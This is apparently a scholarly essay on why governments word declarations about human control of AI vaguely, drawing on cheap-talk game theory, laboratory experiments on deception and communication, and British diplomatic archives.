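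In Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets*, a declining state is unsure whether a rising state's interests conflict with its own. If the declining state hedges with limited containment, a hostile rising state gains less from pretending to cooperate, so cooperation becomes a more credible sign of good intentions. Yoder's signals are acts of cooperation, but the same reasoning can apply to words. In the earlier example, a declaration that humans must stay in control of AI raised belief that the speaker was cautious from 50% to only 60%. If the listener kept up its own research and defences while it talked, and this cut the share of reckless states making the declaration from 60% to 30%, the same declaration would raise that belief to 75%. The listener can't hedge too heavily, because a cautious state also has less reason to promise restraint to a rival that won't respond to it.

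## Explanations for vague statements

A declaration that humans must stay in control of AI leaves open what counts as control. If a machine picks targets and an officer approves each strike after looking at a screen for 20 seconds, is a human in control? Two governments could both endorse the declaration without either knowing how the other would answer.

This couldn't happen in Crawford and Sobel's model, where both sides know exactly which dangers each word covers. The model explains why rivals use broad words, but not why nobody can tell exactly which dangers those words cover.

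### Coarse words and blurred ones

In *Why is Language Vague?*, Lipman (2025) calls a word precise if it describes a well-defined set of objects, and vague if it doesn't. "Over six feet" gives less information than "6 foot 2", but it is just as precise. "Tall" is vague. Someone 10 feet high is tall, and nobody stops being tall by losing a thousandth of an inch, but if we repeat that step often enough, we have to call a one-inch person tall.

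Lipman asks why people use vague words even when they have nothing to hide. In his example, a caller describes Mr. X to a driver who must find him at an airport. The caller knows only Mr. X's height, and the driver can see only who is taller than whom. With two strangers also waiting and heights spread evenly, the driver finds Mr. X a third of the time by guessing. If the caller says "tall" when Mr. X is above the median height and "short" otherwise, and the driver tries the tallest or shortest person accordingly, he succeeds 58% of the time. If the caller instead uses "tall" loosely, with a probability that rises steadily from zero for the shortest people to 100% for the tallest, the driver's success rate falls to 50%.

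Lipman proves that when speaker and listener want the same thing, no vague way of using words beats the best precise way. A speaker who sometimes uses one word and sometimes another for the same thing could do at least as well by always using the better word, or either one if they work equally well. Lipman thinks the models leave out something about how people handle information, and he doesn't conclude that vagueness is useless. He writes in his abstract that he doesn't know why language is vague.

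Égré and Spector (2024) reply in *Explaining vague language* that a vague word can be more informative than a precise one. Lipman answers that they tacitly assume speakers find it hard to report how likely they think each possibility is. If speakers could do this easily, his proof would apply again.

The speakers discussed so far have no conflict of interest with the listener. Blume and Board (2008), in *Intentional Vagueness*, add one. They assume that language is imperfect, so the listener interprets each message with some random error. The speaker has found either a mild danger (0) or a grave one (1) and can send any message from 0 to 1. Suppose the listener thinks a grave danger is 75% likely, the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the speaker wants a response 0.5 higher than the listener would choose. A speaker with a grave finding then sends 1. A speaker with a mild finding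 sends 0.26 instead of 0, the clearest message, so that the listener will more often mistake the finding for a grave one.

When the bias is small enough, this speaker sends 0. In the equilibria that pass Blume and Board's test of stability, the speaker blurs its message more as the conflict of interest grows, though they found exceptions among equilibria that fail the test. Blurred language can also make talk possible where clear language would fail, as lost messages in a noisy channel can. In this example, that happens at biases between 0.5 and 0.75. Conflicting interests can therefore produce blurred wording as well as broad categories, but only if the language was somewhat blurred to begin with.

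### Conflict makes precision unbelievable

The best-known application of Crawford and Sobel's model to official statements is *Cheap Talk and the Fed* (Stein 1989). It argues that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, can't announce its goals both precisely and credibly, because it wants to manipulate what the public expects. The Fed can still credibly announce a range.

Conlon's *Can the government talk cheap?* restates Stein's model, in which a Fed with an exchange-rate target of T wants the public to believe that the target is 2T. The Fed announces a range that contains its target. If the highest possible target is 35, the ranges above zero can be 0 to 1, 1 to 6, and 6 to 35, where each boundary is six times the previous one minus the one before that. A Fed with a target of 5 wants the public to believe 10. Announcing "1 to 6" leads the public to expect 3.5, which is 6.5 too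 low, while announcing "6 to 35" would lead it to expect 20.5, which is 10.5 too high, so the Fed truthfully announces "1 to 6".

Conlon objects that this works only if the Fed can't tell small lies. Haubrich (1995), in *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy*, illustrates the objection with a regulator and a bank that always wants to take 1/24 more risk than the regulator prefers. The regulator announces whether its preferred level is low (below 1/2), medium (1/2 to 5/6) or high (above 5/6). If the bank hears "medium", it guesses that the regulator prefers 2/3 and takes a risk of 17/24. But a regulator that prefers exactly 2/3 could announce "between 5/12 and 5/6". If the bank took this at face value, it would guess 5/8 and take a risk of 2/3. Regulators with other preferences would shift their ranges too, the bank would learn to correct for it, and the ranges would stop being credible.

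The equilibrium therefore holds only if a slight change of wording can greatly change what the listener believes. Conlon finds this implausible for central banks. It seems somewhat less implausible for diplomacy, where governments repeat stock phrases and their rivals treat any departure from them as new information. Haubrich notes that another problem can arise when the regulator faces many banks with different appetites for risk.

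Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026) describes a study of three decades of Federal Reserve announcements, which found that Treasury markets reacted more strongly to news when the Fed's guidance was more precise. A central bank that wanted calm markets might therefore choose vaguer wording, even if it had no wish to mislead anybody.

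If conflicting interests make governments imprecise, their wording should become more precise as their interests converge. Secrecy alone shouldn't help, because the rival is still the listener in a private meeting. A technical standard shouldn't help either, because a biased speaker will misuse whatever words it defines, as in the earlier example of a glossary that divides the scale into thirds.

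### Nobody can yet define or measure the thing

Governments may be vague about control of AI because they don't know what they mean by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of borderline case. In the first, the question is clear but we lack the means to answer it. In the second, the concept is too vague to settle the question. Whether an AI system is hiding its abilities from its testers is probably a question of the first kind, and a better test would help. Whether an officer who approves strikes in 20 seconds is exercising human control is a question of the second kind. Timing him more precisely wouldn't answer it, because somebody would first have to decide what "human control" covers.

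Lipman's proof counts against part of this explanation. A government that can't tell whether its system deceives its testers could still say it thinks there is a 30% chance, so uncertainty alone is no reason to be vague. For uncertainty to explain vagueness, the government must also have no probability in mind. Lipman describes this as having "a vague view of the world" and considers it the real difficulty for theorists. It seems quite likely that governments without an agreed test for deception are in this position.

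If this explanation is right, statements should become more precise once technical standards exist, even between bitter rivals. Closer interests wouldn't help much, since allies would be as unable as rivals to say what they meant. Private texts should be no clearer than public ones, and a government's internal guidelines should use the same loose terms as its declarations.

### Room for the unforeseen

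Contracts often require a party to take "appropriate care" or to act "with all due speed". Lipman suggests that people choose such terms because they fear circumstances they can't yet imagine, and hope the meaning of "appropriate" will be clear enough at the time. Drafters of an AI agreement have the same fear, since a limit on computing power might exempt a dangerous system that stays under it or restrict a harmless one that exceeds it.

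Legal scholars discuss such wording as part of soft law. Koremenos (2011) summarizes a definition by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in which soft law has weaker obligations, less precise wording and less delegation to third parties than an ideal type of hard law. According to *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010), scholars have argued about the concept for years without agreeing.

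Drafters can also prepare for surprises by writing precise rules that soon expire. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* found, in a random sample of agreements from four major areas of international relations, that states limit an agreement's duration more often when uncertainty is greater. So uncertainty about the future can't fully explain why a government chose loose wording over an expiry date. It is an especially weak explanation for non-binding declarations, because a government can replace a precise one almost as easily as a vague one.

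If drafters are vague in order to leave room for surprises, they should be vaguest in texts meant to last and willing to be precise in texts with an expiry date or a scheduled review. A technical standard should help them be precise only a little, since it may be out of date by the time they need it.

### Wording that both sides can sign

A joint text needs words that every government will accept. If one government thinks an officer should have 10 minutes for each strike and another thinks 20 seconds is enough, they can both sign a commitment to "meaningful" control and go on disagreeing. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity.

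Human rights treaties are less precise than other agreements and more likely to include reservations, by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty. Scholars who see vague agreements as empty often cite these treaties. Koremenos (2012), in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, considers the possibility that imprecision is a rational response to a distribution problem, in which states all want an agreement but each prefers a different version of it. If she is right, vague wording doesn't prove that the signatories are insincere.

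Agreeing on a precise definition quickly becomes harder as the number of governments grows. If each government has an 80% chance of accepting a particular definition, independently of the others, two will both accept it 64% of the time, but ten will all accept it only 11% of the time. Larger groups can try several definitions or write exceptions into the text, so the real decline is probably less steep.

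Joint texts are therefore likely to be vaguer than what the same governments say on their own, and vaguer still when more of them sign. Each government's internal papers will probably state its own position clearly. A technical standard will help only if the governments accept the same one, and the dispute may just move to the committee that writes it. After signing, the governments will probably apply the same phrase differently, each fairly confident that its reading is correct.

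This wording tells an outsider that the signatories wanted a common text, but not how far any of them is willing to restrain itself.

### Avoiding blame for a broken promise

Sometimes a leader knows exactly what a promise would require but words it vaguely so that nobody can later show he broke it. This protects him from audience costs at home and a loss of trust abroad.

In an article on the design of international agreements, the legal scholar Andrew Guzman notes that states often make their promises less credible by choosing soft law or by leaving out monitoring and dispute settlement. He finds this puzzling because international law has few means of enforcement, so promises between states are already hard to make credible. States may do this to limit their losses if a promise is broken.

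A reckless state might gain 5 by promising restraint and then racing. If it would lose 10 for a clear breach, it won't make the promise. But if the wording is so loose that critics could prove a breach only three times in ten, the expected loss is 3, and the promise is worth making. The loose wording has turned a promise that carried some penalty back into cheap talk.

A cautious state might also prefer loose wording. It may intend to keep its promise but see a 20% chance that an emergency will force it to break it. Its expected loss is 2 with precise wording and 0.6 with loose wording. But only a cautious state would make the precise promise in this example, so if it values being believed enough, it should accept the extra expected loss of 1.4 and be precise. A rival therefore has a small reason to doubt a government that could easily have been precise and chose not to be.

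Listeners already seem to read wording this way. Koremenos reports that the legal scholar Oscar Schachter noted in 1977 that people often take imprecise or overly general wording to mean that the parties did not intend to be bound. *When and how much to talk*, a working paper on monetary policy, reaches the related conclusion that imprecise announcements can be meaningful only if something constrains the central bank, and that this constraint can greatly reduce the bank's flexibility. A leader who makes a promise vague to keep his options open therefore removes much of what would have made it informative.

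If leaders mainly fear blame at home, they should be more precise in private, where voters and domestic opponents can't hear them. If they mainly fear complaints from the rival, their private promises should be as vague as their public ones. In both cases their promises should be vaguer than their warnings, because a leader can't break a warning. Closer interests should make promises slightly more precise, because leaders would be less tempted to break them. A new technical standard would make breaches easier to prove, so these leaders would probably avoid referring to it.

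### Several audiences at once

A public statement reaches the rival, allies, voters and companies, and the speaker may be vague because it wants them to draw different conclusions. This explanation requires audiences that know different things or respond differently to doubt, since rational listeners who start with the same beliefs and hear the same words will end up with the same beliefs, however vague the words are.

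*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* develops the second possibility in a model of American policy towards Taiwan. If the United States is clearly neutral, it invites a Chinese attack, but if it clearly promises protection, Taiwan spends less on its own defence. The best deterrent is ambiguity in Daniel Ellsberg's sense, where China and Taiwan don't even know the odds that the United States would intervene. If Washington announced that it would decide by tossing a coin, both could plan on a 50% chance. When the odds are unknown, each can prepare for its own worst case, so China behaves as if the United States would defend Taiwan, and Taiwan behaves as if it would not.

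The same reasoning applies poorly to promises of AI restraint. A government might want its rival to believe that it will slow down, and its own companies to believe that it won't. But if listeners prepare for the worst, the rival will prepare for a race and the companies for strict limits, which is the reverse of what the government wanted. Vague promises can please several audiences only if each tends to hear what it hopes for, or if some understand a phrase that means little to the others.

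If governments are vague for this reason, we would expect them to be more precise in private and to describe the same promise differently to different listeners, such as a rival and their own companies. More signatories would also make the wording vaguer if they bring new audiences.

### Doubt that deters

Governments can also be vague about how strong they are. Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction in the late 1990s, but he refused to remove all doubt because he thought that doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons may deter its enemies without inviting sanctions or an arms race. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) gives both examples and shows that such doubt can substitute for weapons.

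In their model, a small power decides whether to invest in weapons and whether to admit inspectors, and a big power then decides whether to attack. Some leaders of the big power are doves, who never attack, and some are hawks, who always attack. Others are opportunists, who attack if they know the small power is unarmed but can be deterred if they think it may be armed.

Suppose half of the leaders are doves, 40% are opportunists and 10% are hawks (these numbers are invented). If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed country faces a 50% chance of attack and an armed one faces 10%, so it has a strong reason to arm. If the country keeps inspectors out and the doubt deters half of the opportunists, it faces a 30% chance of attack whether it is armed or not. Weapons would still help it fight back, but they would no longer make an attack less likely, so it has less reason to buy them. Doves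 and hawks didn't need the information, so they gain when fewer countries arm. The drawback of ambiguity is that some opportunists will attack a country that turns out to be armed.

An armed country could prove that it has weapons by showing them. But the big power might then attack because it concludes that only a reckless government, one that might pass weapons to terrorists, would reveal them.

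Costless statements can determine whether inspections take place. In one equilibrium, opportunists send a tough message, in effect a demand for inspections, while doves and hawks, the least and most dangerous leaders, both send a conciliatory one. The small power is more likely to arm after the tough message because it expects to have to reveal what it has. This equilibrium exists only if hawks are rare enough.

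A country with two adversaries may have a further reason for ambiguity. In *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, Hummel (2015) models a country facing one adversary that would attack if the country looked weak and another that would attack pre-emptively if the country seemed to be building up its strength. Whether ambiguity works depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

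This explanation applies to statements about what a state's AI systems can do, but hardly at all to promises about human control. Baliga and Sjöström note, however, that ambiguity won't last if a country gains too much from showing its weapons, for example in prestige. AI companies win customers by demonstrating their models, so ambiguity is easier to maintain about secret military systems than about commercial ones. A government seeking this kind of deterrence should refuse inspections, be as vague to its rival in private as in public, and become more open as the risk of attack falls.

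### Matching explanations to evidence

The table assumes that only one reason is at work at a time. Real texts may well have several.

| Reason for vagueness | More precise in private? | More precise as interests converge? | More precise once technical standards exist? | Vaguer with more signatories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict makes precision unbelievable | No | Yes | No | Not by itself |
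| Nobody can define or measure the thing | No | No | Yes | No |
| Room for the unforeseen | No | No | A little | No |
| Wording covers disagreement | Yes, in each side's own papers | Yes | If all accept the same one | Yes |
| Leaders avoid blame for a breach | Yes, if they fear critics at home | Slightly | No | No |
| Several audiences | Yes, and different for each | No | No | If they add audiences |
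| Doubt about capability deters | Not to the rival | Yes | No | No |

"AI must remain under human control" fits nearly every explanation in the table, and some pairs of explanations are particularly hard to tell apart from the text alone. For example, a term may be left undefined because no standard definition exists yet or because the states want to leave room for surprises. To tell which, we would have to see whether the wording becomes more precise once a standard appears, which would suggest the first explanation, or when the text has an expiry date, which would suggest the second.

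Conflict and concealed disagreement both produce a phrase broad enough to cover opposing views. Comparing the joint text with what each government says alone helps distinguish them, since conflict should make both the text and the separate statements imprecise. Asking officials whether the phrase covers the officer with 20 seconds would also help. If the phrase is merely coarse, they should agree. If it conceals a disagreement, they will give different answers with equal confidence, and if nobody has defined control, they won't know.

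A leader avoiding blame and a leader addressing several audiences can use the same vague words in public, and both may be more precise in private. Only records of several private conversations would show whether a leader made the same promise in each.

Conflict and deterrence by doubt have almost the same row in the table, since both predict vague claims about capability that become clearer as relations improve. But a state whose precise claims nobody would believe has a reason to let inspectors confirm them, if it can protect its other secrets, while a state that relies on doubt to deter rivals has to keep inspectors out.

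## Laboratory experiments

Models of cheap talk mostly assume that speakers lie whenever lying benefits them and that listeners know this. Since the 1990s, economists have tested this assumption by paying people, usually students, to play games based on these models. In a typical session, a computer shows one player a secret number, that player sends a message to a second player, and the second player chooses an action that determines what both earn. The experimenter can set the bias (how far the two players' interests diverge), which is not possible with real governments.

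### Starting without a common language

Babbling is an equilibrium even between partners who want exactly the same thing, so it matters whether real people get stuck in it. *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), describes a 1998 experiment in which Andreas Blume and three colleagues gave students messages that meant nothing at the start. Each of six speakers learned which of two situations held and sent "A" or "B" to one of six listeners, who chose between two actions. A pair could earn money only if the action fitted the situation. Partners changed at random, and everyone could see which messages speakers had previously sent in each situation.

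In the first round the action fitted 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. By the tenth round it fitted 74%, and by the twentieth 95%. Players who couldn't see the history improved much less.

Roberto Weber and Colin Camerer found in 2003 that a shared shorthand can also hinder communication with newcomers. Pairs of students learned to identify office photographs from each other's descriptions, and one description of several sentences shrank to "PowerPoint". One pair called a picture "Uday Rao", after a professor who looked like a man in it. When a member of another pair joined them, the newcomer did not know who Uday Rao was. The merged groups never regained their earlier speed in the ten rounds they had left. If American and Chinese AI specialists have developed separate vocabularies, some of their early misunderstandings may not come from conflicting interests.

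### More truth than the theory allows

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995) ran the first test of Crawford and Sobel's main predictions in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*. The speaker knew a secret number from 1 to 4 and could name one number or a run of neighbouring ones. The listener then chose an action from 1 to 4. Four speakers and four listeners played 12 rounds together. As the bias grew, messages became less informative and listeners' actions matched the secret number less often, though the second effect was weak between neighbouring levels of bias.

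This design can make it hard to tell whether a listener believes the message. Cai and Wang (2003) point out in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* that a listener who has learned nothing does equally well by choosing 2 or 3. If he breaks the tie by following the message, he looks trusting half the time.

Cai and Wang therefore used the secret numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and let the listener choose any action from 1 to 9. The listener earned most by matching the number, and the speaker earned most if the action exceeded the number by a fixed gap. The gaps were 0.5, 1.2, 2 and 4, which correspond roughly to biases of 0.05, 0.12, 0.2 and 0.4 on Crawford and Sobel's scale. In the three main sessions, groups of 28, 32 and 32 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, played 20 to 31 rounds, and no two people were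 paired more than once.

The table shows correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The first figure in each cell is the prediction of the most informative equilibrium, and the second is the correlation Cai and Wang observed.

| Gap | Secret number and message | Message and action | Secret number and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
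| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.00, 0.21 |

Every correlation falls as the gap widens, as the theory predicts. But except at the smallest gap, speakers revealed more, and listeners relied on them more, than the theory allows, which economists call over-communication.

At a gap of 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information, but the messages in the experiment still carried some. When listeners heard "5", the secret number was 5 only 29% of the time. In 44% of cases it was 1, because a speaker whose number is 1 wants an action of 5. The secret number averaged 3.25 when the message was "5", so a listener who heard it should have chosen about 3. A message can be false most of the time and still inform a listener who knows how people use it.

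At a gap of 4, listeners in this experiment averaged 66 points, less than the 72 they could have expected by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Speakers averaged 37 points, more than the predicted 29. The listeners' choices followed the truth a little, but they also followed the speakers' exaggeration.

In 1999, Robert Forsythe and two colleagues found similar credulity in an experimental market where only the seller knew how good an asset was. The theory predicted no trade, but sellers overstated the quality, and many buyers believed them and paid more than the asset was worth.

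Speakers may exaggerate because experimenters ask them for a number, and a number is easy to inflate. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested this on 74 people, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh. The secret number lay between −100 and 100, and the speaker wanted an action 80 points higher in the first 15 rounds (a bias of 0.4) and 40 points higher in the next 15 (a bias of 0.2). In some sessions speakers chose a number, and in others they typed whatever they liked.

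Free text moved play further from equilibrium, contrary to what Minozzi and Woon expected. The correlation between the secret number and the listener's action was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. The smaller bias still improved communication, bringing actions about 17 points closer to the secret number with text and 13 points closer with numbers. At the larger bias, text raised speakers' average earnings by $1.16 and listeners' by only $0.14, which could be chance. Over-communication therefore doesn't depend on messages being numerical, which matters for diplomacy because diplomats mostly use sentences.

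### Honesty, shallow reasoning or inexperience

Many people dislike lying. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies in which over 44,000 people in 47 countries reported something only they could see, such as the roll of a die, and could earn more by misreporting it. On average they gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. No listener had to decide whether to believe them, so they can't have been honest because they mispredicted how a listener would respond.

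Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer tracked speakers' eyes during a cheap-talk game in 2010. Speakers' pupils widened more when their deception was larger, which could be a sign of guilt or mental effort.

Aversion to lying can't be the whole explanation, because few of Cai and Wang's speakers consistently told the truth. Cai and Wang suggest that people reason only a few steps ahead. At the lowest level, speakers tell the truth and listeners believe them. A speaker one level up takes advantage of such listeners. If the gap is 4 and the secret number is 3, this speaker wants an action of 7 and so says "7". A listener at the same level expects this and subtracts 4. A speaker at the next level expects the subtraction and would like to add 8 to the secret number, but messages stop at 9, so this speaker always says "9". A listener who expects this learns nothing from the message and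 chooses 5, as in babbling.

About 75% of participants fit one of these patterns, and "9" was by far the most common message. This explanation attributes over-communication to people who stop reasoning early. It also explains why average earnings were close to the equilibrium prediction, since naive speakers often met suspicious listeners and the gains and losses tended to cancel.

Two later experiments give this explanation some support. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar over-communication among Taiwanese participants in a five-number game, but the same participants came closer to equilibrium in a simpler game with three numbers. Simplifying the game should have made little difference if aversion to lying were the only cause. Daniel Wood estimated a model that included both limited reasoning and aversion to lying, and found that both mattered but limited reasoning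 mattered more.

Inexperience might also explain over-communication, but the evidence is mixed. Cai and Wang found no clear learning over 31 rounds. In a 2001 experiment by Blume and his colleagues, one type of speaker wanted the listener to recognize it, and another did better by imitating the first. The second type imitated too rarely, so even in the last five of 40 rounds the first type always got its best outcome, which no equilibrium allows. By contrast, *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) reports that exaggeration grew over time and communication unravelled. Its game had two speakers with private biases, which is closer to the position of governments.

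### Two speakers, two issues, two audiences

Battaglini proved that two speakers can reveal everything about two issues if the listener consults each speaker about the right one. Ernest Lai, Wooyoung Lim and Joseph Wang tested this in 2015 using a secret with two parts, left or right and up or down. Two speakers each recommended one of four actions to a listener, and partners changed at random over 50 rounds. Blume, Lai and Lim report that listeners generally identified the secret more often with two speakers than with one.

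Small changes in the design had large effects. Play came much closer to full revelation when each speaker could comment only on the part of the secret where its interests matched the listener's. It moved further from full revelation when the experimenters removed one of the four possible secrets. The two reports together could then indicate the removed secret, and the listener had to guess which speaker had lied.

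In a 2016 experiment by Emanuel Vespa and Alistair Wilson, speakers knew a secret position on each of two circles and sent messages about them to a listener. When each speaker shared the listener's interests about one of the circles, participants came fairly close to full revelation. When each speaker shared the listener's interests only about a combination of the two positions, which in theory is an equivalent case, full revelation disappeared and speakers exaggerated in the direction that suited them.

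The second case is like the earlier example in which a safety institute reports the control problem plus seven times the lead. People seem unlikely to find such an arrangement on their own. A government with several sources on a rival would probably do better to ask each one a plain question about one subject.

In 2014, Marco Battaglini and Uliana Makarov studied how one speaker communicates with two listeners about a secret that was either heads or tails. For some payoffs, the theory predicts that a speaker who would lie to either listener in private will tell the truth to both in public. In an invented example, a cautious state gains 3 if its rival thinks it cautious and 2 if its own companies think it bold, while a bold state gains 2 if its rival thinks it cautious and 3 if its companies think it bold. In private, both kinds of state tell the rival that they are cautious and the companies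 that they are bold, so neither audience learns anything. In public, each state has to give both audiences the same message, and it gets 3 by telling the truth and 2 by lying.

As predicted, participants in Battaglini and Makarov's experiment became more truthful in public in such cases. The experiment also confirmed the opposite prediction, that adding a second listener can stop a speaker from communicating honestly with the first. Whether a public declaration is more believable than a private assurance therefore depends on what the speaker wants each audience to think.

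### When vague messages replace lies

In an experiment by Marta Serra-Garcia, Eric van Damme and Jan Potters (2011), a leader learned whether the return on a joint project was low, intermediate or high, and then decided whether to contribute. A follower saw the leader's decision and then decided whether to contribute too. Both players did best if both contributed whenever the return was intermediate or high. But a follower who knew the return was only intermediate would rather let the leader contribute alone.

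When leaders could send only precise messages, they often lied by calling an intermediate return high. When they could also send vague messages, leaders with an intermediate return used those instead, while leaders with a high or low return generally said so. Careful followers should therefore have concluded that a vague message meant an intermediate return, but followers did not, so vague messages still concealed it.

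Vagueness may also let a speaker who dislikes lying hide unwelcome news from a listener who doesn't ask why the message is vague. Governments may be harder to fool this way because, as Schachter noted, readers of treaties often draw conclusions from imprecise wording.

Marina Agranov and Andrew Schotter (2012) showed that imprecise messages can also help listeners. In their experiment, two listeners earned more if their actions matched. There were four equally likely situations. In two, the listeners preferred different ways of matching. In the third, they had no such conflict, and in the fourth, each had a best action whatever the other did. Listeners who were told only that the fourth situation didn't hold usually coordinated on the obvious choice, but they coordinated less well when they learned that their preferences clashed.

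Agranov and Schotter tested both the coarse message "1, 2 or 3" and the word "low", which is vague unless the listeners know exactly when the speaker uses it. Both improved coordination, and the coarse message worked slightly better. Yet human speakers whose pay depended on the listeners' total earnings often revealed the exact situation, which made the listeners worse off. Two governments choosing a common format for reporting AI incidents could also end up worse off if a full analysis of who gains from each format starts a dispute that neither had expected.

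In Wood's experiment, biased speakers could choose among five precise messages, and some could also send three broader ones, such as "the number is 1, 2 or 3". The broader messages improved communication. Speakers who don't want to reveal everything may therefore be more informative if they can honestly reveal part of it, and a negotiator who insists on an exact answer risks getting a false one.

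### Threats between opponents

Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, studied players with strongly opposed interests. Sixteen people played as defenders and 16 as potential entrants. Each defender faced eight entrants in turn, and each entrant decided whether to challenge. One third of defenders were strong and earned more by fighting a challenger. The rest were weak and earned 160 by giving way but 70 by fighting. Entrants didn't know whether a defender was strong or weak, but they could see the defender's earlier choices.

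The participants first played five repetitions without messages. They then played again, with each defender privately telling each entrant whether it would fight. Later entrants never saw the message, so a defender could not gain a reputation for keeping its word. In theory, every defender should threaten to fight and every entrant should ignore the threat.

Defenders threatened 91% of the time, but their threats still deterred many first entrants. Without messages, 83% of first entrants challenged the defender, and after a threat only 38% did. The effect faded as entrants learned more from the defender's record, and it was gone after the second entrant. Being able to issue threats also seemed to make weak defenders more likely to fight the first entrant, by 16 percentage points on average, although this result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

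Tingley and Walter suggest that a threat might show an entrant that the defender understands the game, since not threatening would be a mistake. Some defenders may also have preferred to be honest or consistent.

These results don't quite show that threats revealed who was strong. The theory predicts that the first entrants will stay out even without messages, because weak defenders should fight early to build a reputation. Without messages, 83% of them challenged, so play was far from equilibrium, and threats brought it closer. A threat may just have reminded both players why a weak defender would fight. Participants also always played without messages first, so practice could explain some of the change. Tingley and Walter think this unlikely, because entrants had hardly changed their behaviour over the first five repetitions.

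Promises of restraint have sometimes worked in the laboratory too. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared costless statements of intention with letting players observe a partner's past behaviour. Both made cooperation and coordination more likely, and which worked better depended on the game. The statements were informative because they correlated with what players later did, and listeners acted on what they heard. Tingley and Walter also cite a 1995 study by Stephen Majeski and Shane Fricks in which talk increased cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma, where a promise to cooperate shouldn't be credible. In other experiments they cite, talk had little effect on bargaining between opponents, or helped liars only until their partners found out and punished them.

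### Students and governments

The result most likely to carry over to governments is that talk becomes less informative as interests diverge. Experiments have found this whether the speaker's secret had four possible values or 201, and whether messages were numbers or free text. The result requires only that speakers respond to incentives, which governments presumably do at least as much as students.

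The extra honesty is less likely to carry over to states. If it comes from shallow reasoning, foreign ministries should show less of it, because they employ people to think about what a rival's words are meant to achieve. Tingley and Walter strongly suspect that leaders vary in skill about as much as their participants did, but they have no data on leaders. If it comes from a dislike of lying, it may be weaker when a dozen officials have edited a statement, because each may feel less responsible for it than a student who knows he has typed a false number.

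Abeler and colleagues found that the preference for honesty persisted when payments were 500 times larger. This weakens the objection that laboratory payments are small, though the larger payments were still far from the stakes of an arms race. Laboratories also don't seem to make people unusually honest. *The Truth About Lies*, a meta-analysis of 565 experiments on dishonesty by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, found more dishonesty in laboratory studies than in field studies. These findings don't show how diplomats behave, but they count against dismissing the honesty as a peculiarity of the laboratory.

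Rivalry may make costless statements less informative. Most participants in these experiments are paid for their own results and have no reason to care whether a stranger earns more. Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025) found that some speakers deceived listeners even when their interests didn't conflict, apparently to stop the listeners from earning more than them. Miscommunication was more common than in earlier experiments, although some participants still seemed reluctant to lie.

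Suppose that telling the truth earns the speaker 6 and the listener 10, while a successful lie earns the speaker 5 and the listener 2. If each cares only about their own earnings, both prefer the truth. But if the speaker loses half a point of satisfaction for every point by which the listener is ahead, the truth is worth 4 to the speaker and the lie is still worth 5. A government that finds a way to prevent AI accidents could have the same reason to keep it from a rival, even if sharing it would make both countries safer.

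## Diplomatic archives and statistics on past disputes

An experimenter knows what the speaker has seen and can check whether the listener's choice follows it, which researchers can't do for historical disputes. In *Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020), a discussion of Trager's work, the political scientist Anne Sartori notes that statistical studies of past disputes have therefore mostly counted what governments did next. Kenneth Schultz, for example, asked whether targets back down more often when a democracy threatens them. Trager describes a 2015 study in which Kurizaki and Whang found signs of audience costs in past crises, with higher costs in more democratic states. Many other scholars doubt that these costs influence crises much.

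Whether a government backs down is weak evidence of whether a threat changed its beliefs. A government that was already 80% sure of an attack may give way without learning anything new from the threat, and one that fully believes a threat may still prefer to fight. Studies of audience costs also deal with public threats, which aren't quite cheap talk. By their logic, a leader who means to fight has no reason to avoid the most explicit threat available, because he won't have to back down. But leaders often hedge, and Trager thinks it remains unclear how theories of crises should account for this.

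### What British officials concluded from talk

In *How Perceptions of Intentions Form* (2017), a chapter of his book *Diplomacy*, Trager tried to measure beliefs directly, using papers in which officials recorded their conclusions and reasons. The papers came from the Confidential Print, the documents that the British Foreign Office circulated to the cabinet, the monarch and its own officials. Trager writes that from the 1850s it included nearly every important Foreign Office document. A team of 22 students worked on coding the papers at various times between 2007 and 2014.

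An appendix to the book, *The Inference Dataset* (2017), sets out the coding rules. Each entry is a conclusion that British officials drew between 1855 and July 1914 about the behaviour or intentions of Austria-Hungary, France, Germany or Russia. The conclusion had to concern relative power, the use of force, alliances or the control of territory. The coders recorded each conclusion and the reason given for it. If an official gave two reasons for one conclusion, they made two entries. If he repeated himself, they made one entry and noted the number of repetitions.

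Trager reports that about half of these inferences came from diplomatic encounters. Sartori adds that a much smaller share came from military factors, such as weapons programmes and calculations of relative power. The officials who drew the inferences were experienced and were writing for colleagues who had to act on their judgment, so it's hard to maintain that governments learn only from costly signals.

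However, this figure is the share of recorded inferences that came from diplomacy, not the share of diplomatic statements that anybody believed. Suppose officials heard 1,000 statements and read 100 military reports, and drew 50 conclusions from each source. Diplomacy would account for half of the conclusions, even though only one in 20 statements led to a conclusion, compared with one in two reports. Some diplomatic encounters also involve a public pledge or an alliance, so not all of diplomacy's share came from costless talk.

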